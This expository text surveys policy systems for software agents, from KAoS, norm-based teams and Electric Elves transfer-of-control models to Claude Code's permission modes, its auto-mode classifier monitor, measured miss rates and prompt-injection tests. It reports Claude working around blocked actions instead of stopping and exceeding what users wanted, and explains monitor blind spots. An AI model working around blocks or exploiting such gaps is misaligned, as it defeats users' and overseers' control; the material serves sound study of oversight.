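KAoS is a set of services for writing, checking and enforcing policies, which designers can connect to several kinds of agent software. A policy can be one of four types: it permits an action, forbids one, requires one or waives a requirement. Each policy specifies the actors and the class of actions it covers, its priority, when it was last updated and where the software enforces it. A policy that requires an action also specifies the event that triggers the requirement. An author can add the reason for a policy and a penalty for breaking it.

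KAoS stores the meaning of these terms in an ontology, a set of definitions that a program can reason with. Suppose the travel office forbids agents to send personal data outside the company. If the ontology classes passport numbers as personal data and hotels as outside parties, KAoS can infer that the ban covers giving a hotel a passport number, although the ban mentions neither. The core ontology had more than 100 classes, and designers could add their own. Someone has to write the definitions first, as with the domain axioms of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

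A person or an agent can query KAoS before acting to find out whether policies permit an action, which obligations the action would trigger and which details are missing from the request. KAoS can also work out how to change a forbidden action so that it complies, for example by removing one recipient from a message. The agent then doesn't have to guess at alternatives after a refusal. On a desktop computer of the time, adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds and a query took a few milliseconds, so checking each action was practical.

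When an administrator adds a policy, KAoS checks it for conflicts with existing ones. It resolves conflicts by priority number and update time, favoring higher numbers and more recent updates. If these don't settle a conflict, KAoS prompts the administrator, who can delete a policy, change the priorities or have the software trim one policy to remove the overlap, much like the curtailment described earlier.

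This version of KAoS did not compare the ranks of the people who issued the policies, so an administrator had to reflect rank in the priority numbers. It also did not flag policies that did harm only in combination. For example, one policy could forbid an agent to contact anyone inside its department while another forbade it to contact anyone outside. The two policies did not contradict each other, but together they stopped the agent from contacting anyone.

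### Choosing which limit to change

Detecting that an agent is stuck doesn't determine how to help it. Jung and colleagues list four ways to widen what an agent can achieve:

- remove an obstacle in its environment
- give it more permissions
- provide outside help, which adds to what it can do jointly
- release it from an obligation, which frees its resources

An agent with more options has more to consider, which takes more computation. A policy can save the agent work by ruling out actions in advance.

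KAoS leaves the choice to people. *Kaa* (2005) introduced an extension, "KAoS adjustable autonomy", that uses decision theory as well as the ontology. The extension represents a choice as an influence diagram, which links the available decisions to uncertain events and to the value of each outcome. A program can then calculate the expected value of each decision and pick the one with the highest.

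For example, suppose that at half past five every approved hotel with online booking is full. Another approved hotel has rooms but takes reservations only by telephone. The agent also has to file an expense report by six, which would take up time it could spend watching for cancellations. Let a room be worth 100 points. With invented probabilities and costs, the calculation might look like this:

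| Change | Chance of getting a room | Cost of the change | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Permission: allow hotels that are not on the approved list | 95% | 30 | 65 |
| Obligation: postpone the expense report | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| Capability: have the travel desk telephone the hotel | 80% | 10 | 70 |

Telephoning is the best choice here, even though widening the permission would be more likely to get a room. If the travel desk were busy and the chance of success by telephone fell to 60%, the expected value of telephoning would fall to 50, and widening the permission would be better.

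The result depends heavily on the numbers, which someone has to supply. It also depends on who may make the change. A program could calculate that waiving the approved list is best but lack the institutional power to waive it, so it could only recommend the waiver to the travel office.

### Norms that an agent can choose to break

An enforced policy doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but the agents in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017) reason about whether to comply. The thesis is about teams of people and software agents, intended for uses such as disaster response. It defines autonomy as "freedom to select a course of action", and how much of it each member has should vary with the circumstances.

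Dybalova's framework varies agents' autonomy through norms. Each norm specifies an obligation or a prohibition, the circumstances in which it applies, a fixed numerical priority and a sanction. An agent weighs the priorities and sanctions when it decides what to do. A norm that requires only a result leaves the team free to choose the method, and members can narrow that freedom by creating further norms about how to reach it. Because each norm applies only in stated circumstances, a team's autonomy can shrink in an emergency and recover afterwards without anyone reprogramming the agents.

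The framework also has norms for whole groups. A team's obligation to get six colleagues to Vienna by Monday, for example, might divide into separate obligations to book flights, reserve rooms and arrange a minibus. If every member meets their own obligation, the team meets the shared one. One of these separate obligations can itself fall on a smaller group. Designers can specify which member is responsible for a group norm and how the sanction falls on the team, which Norman and Reed's logic of shared responsibility leaves open.

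Dybalova tested a prototype in two studies with Colored Trails, a computer game in which players cross a board of coloured squares by spending chips of matching colours. Mixed teams played under norms, with a person coordinating the team in some games and a software agent in others. The first study also included games with a flexible coordinator. Dybalova concludes that norms can coordinate mixed teams and make it easier to vary autonomy with context. These results support the feasibility of using norms, but they do not show that norms work better than simply assigning each member a fixed role, and the game had none of the danger or scale of a disaster.

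Also, a sanction deters an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Dybalova's agents do so because their programming language makes them weigh sanctions. A designer who can't rely on agents to do this needs software that stops the forbidden action.

### Claude Code as a policy system

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read and edit files, run commands on the user's computer and contact other machines. The AI model, Claude, requests each action, and the surrounding software carries it out. This lets the software check every request against a set of policies before carrying it out.

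A permission mode sets which actions go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project, and a few other actions such as starting a helper agent | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands | Code that the user will review afterwards |
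| Plan | Reading files, plus commands that a second model approves | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to background checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Actions approved in advance, while the software refuses anything else that needs approval | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines where mistakes can do little damage |

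The user can change the mode with a keyboard shortcut or a menu while the agent is working. Anthropic points out that asking Claude in the chat to change it does not work. The user has institutional power over the mode, but sending a chat message does not count as using that power.

Users can also add rules for particular actions. Since a 2026 update, a new rule applies from the agent's next action, where previously it applied only after the agent finished its turn. Administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. Sessions already in auto mode used to keep it until they ended, but Anthropic changed this in later versions, and those sessions now leave auto mode when the new setting reaches them. The change makes sense for an administrator who has just found a reason to distrust the mode.

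Claude Code also restricts who can loosen these limits. A software project can contain a settings file that any contributor may be able to edit. Claude Code ignores settings in that file that would start it in auto mode or bypass permissions. Otherwise, downloading a stranger's project could give the agent more autonomy than the user had chosen.

### The order of the checks

A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the action run. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic gives the example of a user who denies all commands to Amazon's cloud service but allows one that lists stored files. The software blocks that command too, even though the rule allowing it is more specific.

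This order differs from the legal rules discussed earlier, which can favour the more specific or the later rule. Because the order is fixed, a user can be sure that no permission, however recent or specific, will override a deny rule. But anyone who wants an exception has to narrow the deny rule itself. Deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permissions.

Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's tools get a longer sequence of checks. A request passes through hooks, which are the developer's own checking programs, and then through deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules. If none of these settles the request, Anthropic says it goes to a final function that the developer supplies. An ask rule sends the request straight to that function, which could prompt a person to decide.

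In auto mode, the order for each action is as follows:

1. The user's deny, ask and allow rules apply first. A few sensitive actions, such as writing to Claude's own configuration, go on to a further check even if a rule allows them.
2. Actions that only read data go ahead, as do edits to files in the project. The user can review those edits later and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and the starting of helper agents.
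4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

Entering auto mode also suspends any permission from the user that is broad enough to let the agent run any program. Many people allow whole families of commands to avoid constant questions, and some of these permissions are that broad. If they stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The software restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

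### Judging what the user authorised

When a user delegates a task openly, the classifier has to decide whether the request also authorised the step that the agent has chosen. Anthropic has it apply four levels of rules:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data such as code or secrets to outside parties.
2. Soft denials block destructive or risky actions unless something below overrides them.
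3. Allowances make exceptions to the soft denials.
4. The user's explicit intent overrides any remaining soft denial, provided that the user's message directly describes the exact action.

Force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, is one action under a soft denial. A user authorises it by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo". Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In effect, the policy requires strong permission for risky actions and only weak permission for routine file edits.

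The organisation and the user can both add rules, and the software combines their lists. A user can't remove the organisation's soft denials but can override one by adding an allowance. If an organisation needs a limit that its users can't waive, Anthropic advises it to write an ordinary deny rule in settings that administrators control, because the software applies that rule before the classifier runs.

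The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the actions Claude has requested, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for these exclusions. Claude might produce a persuasive but mistaken argument that an action is safe, and a web page might contain text written to hijack the agent. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If Claude asks to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

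When Anthropic tried giving the classifier Claude's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier became worse at catching cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It missed the fewest cases when given only Claude's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Delegation to a helper agent needs extra checks. The helper receives its instructions from the main agent in the same form as a user's request, so a task that the main agent invented would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It then reviews each of the helper's actions and, at the end, the helper's whole record. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent receives the results with a warning.

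### When a decision returns to the person

Auto mode still prompts the user when an action matches an ask rule or when a tool's maker requires a person's answer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software pauses auto mode and prompts the user about the next action. Auto mode restarts if the user approves that action.

A single block does not usually interrupt the user. They see a notice and can approve a retry while Claude continues with a different approach, so a mistaken block normally requires only one more attempt. The limit on repeated blocks is for cases where the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or where the classifier lacks enough information about the user's systems.

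These arrangements depend on somebody being there to answer. When Claude Code runs from a script with no way to ask, a repeatedly blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Auto mode's first version ended the run at that point. "Don't ask" mode refuses every action that would otherwise prompt a question. The same ask rule can therefore transfer control to a person in one mode and prohibit the action in another.

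### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. In March 2026 Anthropic published rates for both errors. Among 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 cases, the underlying rate for these cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

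The system achieves these rates by checking actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier processes the same information again, this time reasoning before it answers.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real excesses missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
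| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. Anthropic accepts this because a tool that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would constantly disrupt long tasks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted a general request, or approval of a similar earlier action, as the user's consent.

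Anthropic considered auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully examined every action.

Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into records of coding work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes did more than fit known examples. The 7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%, because these attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas the earlier cases came from an agent trying too hard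 to help.

A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 attempts to hijack agents through hostile text in the material they read. None succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against these models was still only 0.09%, so almost all the resistance in this test came from the models themselves. A reviewer made a larger difference in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

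### The change of default in August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some received a one-time offer to switch. Newer versions extend the default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code generally. By default, the agent therefore has much more autonomy than it had at the start of the year, and users who want to approve each action have to choose that setting.

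Anthropic bases its case for the change on how its users handle approval requests, nearly all of which they accept. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved in 800 sessions, and the tester rejected a command that auto mode allowed in six.

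The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the testers were working in an artificial environment and had less to lose than programmers on their own projects. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and the March figures suggest that the classifier performs worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

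### A reviewer that can ask

Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, added a similar feature in November 2026. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, explain that Kiro already had rules to allow, deny or ask about an action. The new feature adds a fourth option, "evaluate", which sends any action the rules don't cover to a language model, currently one of Anthropic's.

Kiro's reviewer can run the action, block it or, if it can't decide, ask the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier only allows or blocks actions, and the user is normally consulted after repeated blocks or when Claude decides to ask. Kiro's approach brings uncertain cases to a person sooner but interrupts the user more often. Both systems return to asking the user after three blocks in a row, although Kiro counts steps that contain a blocked action.

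In one week of use inside Amazon, rules decided about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. Of the actions it reviewed, it blocked under 1% and sent about 2% to the user, which is roughly six of every thousand actions overall. Giri and Raina don't report how many of the reviewer's decisions were right, so these figures measure convenience, not safety. Unlike auto mode, the feature is off by default.

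### Limits that software enforces and limits that an agent follows

A user who doesn't want Claude to publish any code has several ways to impose that limit. Each depends on something different to hold the agent back:

| Form of the limit | What holds the agent to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the project's notes | Claude's own compliance | Claude may misread it or fail to follow it |
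| "Don't push" in the chat, in auto mode | The classifier as well as Claude | The classifier may misjudge, or the message may drop out of a long conversation |
| A deny rule | The software that carries out actions | It covers only the actions that its author described |
| A sandbox, which walls off files and networks | The operating system | Someone has to configure it for each legitimate need |

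An instruction is a norm in the full sense because the agent can break it. But a deny rule that blocks an action turns the prohibition into an inability, at least for as long as the rule covers the case. In the terms of Jung and colleagues, the limit moves from self-directedness to self-sufficiency. The most extreme case in Claude Code occurs when a user denies a whole tool. The software then removes the tool from what Claude receives, so Claude has no indication that it could have asked for it.

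A limit stated in the chat is stronger than an instruction but weaker than a deny rule. The classifier blocks actions that conflict with the limit, even ones that the standard rules allow, until the user lifts it. If the user has said to wait for a review before publishing, Claude can't lift the limit by concluding that the review has taken place. But the software doesn't store the limit as a rule, so the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a conversation grows too long, the software condenses it and may lose the message that stated the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

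Deny rules also have gaps. A rule about a command matches its text, but the user usually cares about its result, which a program can often produce in another way. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends combining it with a sandbox. The employee's travel budget has the same weakness if the company enforces it only in the booking system. A spending limit set by the bank that issued the card would apply to every purchase the agent made with it, including those outside the booking system.

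Even an enforced limit relies partly on the agent's cooperation. When the classifier blocks an action, the software enforces the block, but it only instructs Claude to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that in most of the cases it had found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A designer who wants an agent to stop at a limit, and not just fail at one forbidden action, has to train it to stop or also enforce limits on the alternatives.

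## Calculating when to pass a decision between agent and person

Claude Code's auto mode returns a decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row. This rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't depend on whether the user is at the keyboard or how much harm a delay would do. Scerri and colleagues instead calculate when to transfer control. Their model compares plans for passing a decision back and forth and selects the one with the highest expected utility, the average value of a plan's possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood.

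### Rules that choose once

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, one of the earlier systems that chose once between acting and asking. It read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected utility of acting is then:

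EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The value of each outcome is u, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest result. Suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice 0, and asking 0.8 either way. The program should do nothing when p is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between. These thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the threshold for acting should rise. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

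*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applies similar reasoning to interruptions. The program it describes compares the harm of disturbing the user now with the expected loss from leaving a message unread until the user would have looked anyway. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being urgent, and an urgent message loses 2 points of value for every minute it goes unread. The expected loss is 0.2 points a minute. If the user will probably check email in half an hour, an alert now avoids an expected loss of 6 points. That justifies an interruption if the harm is 4 points but not if it is 9, as it might be during a presentation. Several messages can also share one alert, which may be worthwhile even if none would justify an interruption alone.

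Scerri and colleagues mention three simpler rules for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. The first, from work on maintenance robots, applies whenever the agent is very uncertain. The second, which they attribute to Dorais and colleagues, applies when a mistake by the agent could cause serious harm. The third applies when the agent can't make the decision at all. For instance, a NASA life-support system asked engineers for laboratory results that its sensors could not supply.

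Each of these rules gives the agent a good reason to ask, but none requires it to weigh that reason against the rest of the situation. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain will interrupt people over trivial choices, and one that asks whenever the stakes are high may ask someone who is asleep and cannot answer.

### When other people are waiting

If a user ignored LookOut's question, its animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This did little harm, because the user could still add the appointment by hand and nobody else was waiting for it.

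Waiting for a user's reply was a bigger problem for the assistants that Scerri and colleagues were building in their Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California. Each assistant acted for one member of a research group. One of its jobs was to decide whether its user would make a meeting on time, so that the others could start, wait or reschedule. The user usually knew this better than the assistant, but while the assistant waited for a reply, the other members could be sitting in the meeting room.

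As with the Vienna flight, the assistant cannot safely wait for the person or decide without them. Use of an early version of the assistants showed that a fixed time limit does not solve the problem, because the decision passes to the assistant when the limit expires, however poor its judgement on that question.

Scerri and colleagues therefore describe each problem by six things:

- the agent
- the joint activity, such as a meeting
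- the agent's role in it, such as making sure that its user arrives on time
- the coordination constraints, which relate that role to what other people are doing, such as everyone arriving together
- the decision to make
- the people and agents who are able to make it

The coordination constraints are the main addition to the earlier rules. They let the agent account for how much a late decision would harm the whole group, and the agent can sometimes change these constraints.

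### Strategies

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of two kinds of action. One kind gives the decision to somebody, possibly with a time limit. The other, written D, changes the coordination constraints to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

Let H be the person and A the agent:

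| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once |
| H | The agent asks the person and waits indefinitely |
| H(5)A | The agent asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides alone |
| H(5)DH(10)A | The agent asks, waits five minutes, buys time, leaves the question open for another ten minutes, then decides alone |
| ADAH | The agent tries to decide, buys time if it can't, tries again, then asks the person |

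In ADAH the agent may fail to decide in time, perhaps because it is busy with more urgent work. A strategy can also include more than one person. With three possible deciders and five transfers, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible orders, before adding D actions or choosing time limits.

The agent has to plan the sequence in advance because the value of each step depends on what follows. Giving the employee five minutes to decide is a better option if the agent can make a reasonable choice afterwards. One long postponement may annoy people less than several short ones, but an agent that considers only its next step might keep choosing a short one.

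### The four inputs

To calculate a strategy's expected utility, the agent needs four things:

1. **Decision quality**, Qₕ(t) for the person and Qₐ(t) for the agent. This is the expected value of the decision each would make at time t, including the harm from possible mistakes. It can change with time. An agent choosing a speaker from a list of volunteers, for example, can choose better once more people have replied.
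2. **Response probability**, P(t), which describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment. Scerri and colleagues used an average response time of five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one reached on a handheld device.
3. **Wait cost**, W(t), the total cost to the group if nobody has decided by time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops rising at a deadline after which further delay does no more damage.
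4. **The value and cost of D.** The value, v, is how far D moves the clock back for calculating wait costs. The cost, c, is what the group pays for the change.

If an agent postpones a meeting by 15 minutes at its scheduled start, v is 15. The group's wait costs are then the same as if the meeting were still 15 minutes away. The cost c covers the inconvenience of the new time, which is small for a chat between two colleagues and large for a full lecture room.

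### The expected-utility formulas

A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. To evaluate a strategy, the agent multiplies the value at each possible time by the probability that the answer comes then, and adds up the results. N(T) is the probability that the person has not answered by time T, when the agent takes back control. The formulas below assume that the agent can decide instantly.

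| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A | Qₐ(0) − W(0) |
| H | ∫_0^∞ P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − W(t)) dt |
| H(T)A | ∫_0^T P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − W(t)) dt + N(T) × (Qₐ(T) − W(T)) |

In the last row, the integral covers cases where the person answers in time, and the other term covers cases where the agent has to decide.

Now suppose the agent takes a D action at time Δ and leaves the person in control until T. After Δ, the total cost of delay is:

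L(t) = W(Δ) + (W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)) + c

The group has already incurred W(Δ). From then on, costs grow as they would have grown v minutes earlier, and the group also pays c. The expected utility of the whole strategy is:

∫_0^Δ P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − W(t)) dt + ∫_Δ^T P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − L(t)) dt + N(T) × (Qₐ(T) − L(T))

The signs here follow the paper's list of equations. Its running text reverses two of these signs, which would make a decision more valuable the longer the group waited for it.

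### How long to wait

Suppose three colleagues are travelling to Vienna with the employee, and all four want to take the same flight. The agent has to tell the colleagues whether the group is flying in the morning or the evening, and they can't book their seats until it does. The employee's choice would be worth 20 points and the agent's guess 12. The employee takes five minutes to answer on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. This gives a response rate r of 0.2 per minute. The wait cost is W(t) = 0.1t², so it reaches 2.5 points after five minutes and 10 after ten.

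At any moment T, waiting slightly longer has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is the chance that the employee answers, multiplied by the 8 points by which the employee's choice is better. The cost is the rate at which the wait cost is rising, W′(T). The agent should take control back when the two are equal:

W′(T) = r × (20 − 12)

0.2T = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6

T = 8 minutes

By then, the employee has answered in about 80% of cases. The table compares this limit with others:

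| How long the agent waits | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 |
| 2 minutes | 14.3 |
| 5 minutes | 15.7 |
| 8 minutes | 16.0 |
| 15 minutes | 15.6 |
| Indefinitely | 15 |

Asking with a limit of 8 minutes is worth 4 points more than deciding alone. The exact limit matters less, since any limit between 5 and 15 minutes scores within about half a point of the best.

The time limit helps here because the wait cost accelerates. If the wait cost were linear, W(t) = kt, waiting another minute would have the same expected benefit and add the same wait cost at minute 20 as at minute one. The agent should then wait until the employee answers if k is below 1.6 and decide at once if k is above 1.6, and a time limit never improves on the better of these two strategies. For k = 1, waiting indefinitely is worth 15, while stopping after eight minutes is worth 14.4. For k = 2, deciding at once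 is worth 12, while stopping after eight minutes is worth 10.4.

How the loss from waiting changes over time therefore matters as much as its size. Horvitz and colleagues assume a constant rate of loss for each kind of email, which may be reasonable for a message that slowly loses its value. The assumption suits a group of people on a call less well, because they have other things to do and their patience runs out.

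### When to take control back

Scerri and colleagues prove three lemmas about which strategies are worth considering. Lemma 1 is that a strategy should end with the agent taking the decision if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected loss from continuing to wait is greater than the advantage of the person's decision over the agent's.

In the flight example, if the employee hasn't answered after t minutes, waiting indefinitely will lose the group another t + 5 points on average. At three minutes, this equals the 8-point difference in quality. From then on, deciding immediately is better than waiting indefinitely, so by the lemma the strategy should end with A. The lemma doesn't determine when the agent should take control back. In this example, waiting until minute eight is better than either deciding at minute three or waiting indefinitely.

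The paper's formula for this lemma uses the initial response probabilities. For the comparison to work, these must account for the person not having answered yet, as the figure of t + 5 does.

Lemma 1 also implies that an agent that was right to ask should go on waiting if the person is as likely to answer in one minute as in another and the wait cost doesn't accelerate. This holds even if the total cost of the wait could become very large, because the expected future cost is the same at every moment. The linear case above is an example.

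### When to buy time

According to Lemma 2, a D action is worth taking if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than c. Suppose that at minute eight, instead of deciding alone, the agent can ask the colleagues to leave the call and come back later. This adds 2 points of inconvenience and sets the clock back by eight minutes.

If the agent has no answer by minute eight, waiting has already lost 6.4 points, whatever the agent does next. Deciding at that point is worth 12. Gaining more time returns the agent to its starting position, worth 16.0, minus a 2-point penalty, so it is better by about 2 points. The agent reaches minute eight without an answer in only 20% of cases, so adding D raises the expected utility of the whole strategy by about 0.4, from 16.0 to 16.4.

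Extra time is most useful when the person is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer. If the employee took a minute to answer on average, the agent would reach minute eight without an answer about once in 3,000 cases and would hardly ever need D. If the employee took an hour, a fresh start would gain only about 0.04 points over deciding alone, too little to justify losing 2 points to get it.

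The benefit of gaining time through D also depends on the wait cost accelerating. If the wait cost rises by the same amount every minute, moving the clock back from minute 16 to minute 8 saves nothing, because the next minute adds the same amount at either point. Moving it back to a time before the group began to incur wait costs would still help. D has no value after the deadline, when the wait cost has stopped rising.

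By Lemma 3, any number of D actions can be the best number for a strategy, for some combination of waiting penalty, response probability and decision quality. In the flight example, a second delay at minute 16 would add another 0.08 points if its penalty were also 2. If the colleagues had lost patience and the penalty were 5, the agent should decide alone, because a fresh start is worth only 4 points more than its own decision.

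A designer therefore can't choose one strategy for every situation, and a longer strategy isn't necessarily better. But the lemmas let the designer rule out many strategies. For example, if people answer at a steady rate and each minute of delay does the same harm, the designer can ignore strategies in which the agent asks a person, waits eight minutes, and then decides itself.

### Planning one step at a time

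The formulas above assume that the person's situation stays fixed, but it can change while the agent works. An employee who leaves the office with a handheld device may take an hour to answer instead of five minutes. With the slower response, the agent in the flight example should wait only 40 seconds before deciding alone, so a strategy chosen while the employee was at a desk could soon be wrong.

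Scerri and colleagues handle this with a Markov decision process, a model that divides a problem into states and actions. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and the action the agent takes. Solving the model produces a policy, which here means a table of the best action in every state, not an enforceable norm.

The basic version has these parts:

- **States.** Each state records who has control, whether that party has answered, and the time. The process ends when somebody decides or the deadline passes.
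- **Actions.** The agent can transfer control to any of the possible deciders, take a D action or wait.
- **Transitions.** If the person has control, the probability of reaching an "answered" state in the next step comes from P(t). A D action moves the clock back by v.
- **Rewards.** An answer earns its decision quality. Each step without one costs the increase in W, and each D action costs c.

The best action now depends on the values of the states that may follow. The computer therefore estimates those values and refines them repeatedly until they barely change, a standard procedure called value iteration.

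In the flight example with one-minute steps, the employee has an 18% chance of answering in each step, so waiting one more step gains an average of 0.18 × 8, or about 1.45 points. At minute six, waiting another minute loses only 1.3 points, so the agent waits. At minute seven it loses 1.5, so the agent takes control back. This is a minute earlier than the exact answer because the process can act only at whole minutes and has to count a whole minute's loss each time. With five-minute steps, the agent would take control back at minute five.

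Shorter time steps are more accurate but increase the number of states. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) argue that dividing time into steps makes planning slow and transfers of control inaccurate, and they propose a method that plans in continuous time. In the flight example, coarse steps lose only about 0.3 points. The loss would be larger if the wait cost jumped at a particular moment, such as when a fare expired.

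### The model for meetings

When an agent represents one person in a group, the states also have to record what the others expect. If a meeting was due at 3:00, the user has asked to move it to 3:15, and the agent thinks the user will arrive at 3:30, the states need to include all three times. The gap between 3:00 and 3:15 measures how far the group has had to change its plans, and the gap between 3:15 and 3:30 measures how long people will wait if the agent does nothing more.

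The reward for each state and action combines several considerations, each with a weight that the designer sets:

- the value of getting an answer from someone other than the agent
- the cost of departing from the original plan
- the cost of leaving the group without information
- the cost of a mismatch between what the group expects and what the agent expects
- the value of the joint activity if it goes ahead
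- the cost of contacting the person, which is higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a window on a workstation

The Electric Elves system gave separate values to a meeting itself and to the user's presence at it. An assistant could therefore let a large meeting start without a user who was only going to listen, and postpone a small one in which its user had a central role. The penalty for rescheduling depended on the size of the meeting, the length of the delay and how often the meeting had already moved. A fourth change carried an infinite penalty, so no assistant would choose it.

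The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time finely. Assistants couldn't observe whether a user intended to come, so they used the user's location as a clue. A user who was away from the department just before the meeting would probably be late. The model also included the probability that a user would move from one place to another.

A policy from this model contains many strategies. In one case, it had the assistant ask the user, wait while the user didn't reply, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes on its own if the user's location suggested a late arrival. If the user had moved elsewhere, the same policy could have led to a different sequence. These sequences follow from the probabilities and rewards, so the designer doesn't write them out.

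### Constraints that users set

Users often know things about themselves that a designer doesn't, such as that they always answer messages at their desks. Few could express this as a probability function or a set of weights. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users state constraints directly, with a tool for selecting the situations and actions involved. There are four kinds:

| Constraint | Condition that the policy must meet | In the Vienna trip |
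|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Zero probability of ever reaching it | The total cost is above 400 euros |
| Forbidden action | Zero probability of ever taking it in the stated situation | Choosing a hotel alone while the employee is at a desk |
| Required state | Certainty of reaching it | The employee has an itinerary |
| Required action | Certainty of taking it in the stated situation | Asking the employee before paying |

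The first two work as prohibitions on the planner and the others as obligations. For instance, some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade every action except asking in certain situations, which obliged the assistant to ask if such a situation arose. A required action is stronger, because the policy must also make sure that the situation arises.

These constraints affect earlier decisions too. If a user forbids every possible action in some state, the state becomes forbidden. Any action that might lead there is then forbidden, and so on back through the plan. The planner therefore avoids dead ends several steps in advance. Excluding these options also reduces the planner's computation.

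When the planner compares two actions, it first prefers one that can't lead to a forbidden state or action. If the actions tie, it prefers the one that meets more requirements, and if they still tie, it compares expected utility. The agent therefore never breaks a constraint it could have kept just to gain utility. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the prohibition takes priority, although a designer can reverse this order. The planner can also detect that it can't satisfy every constraint and notify the user, who may prefer to change one of them.

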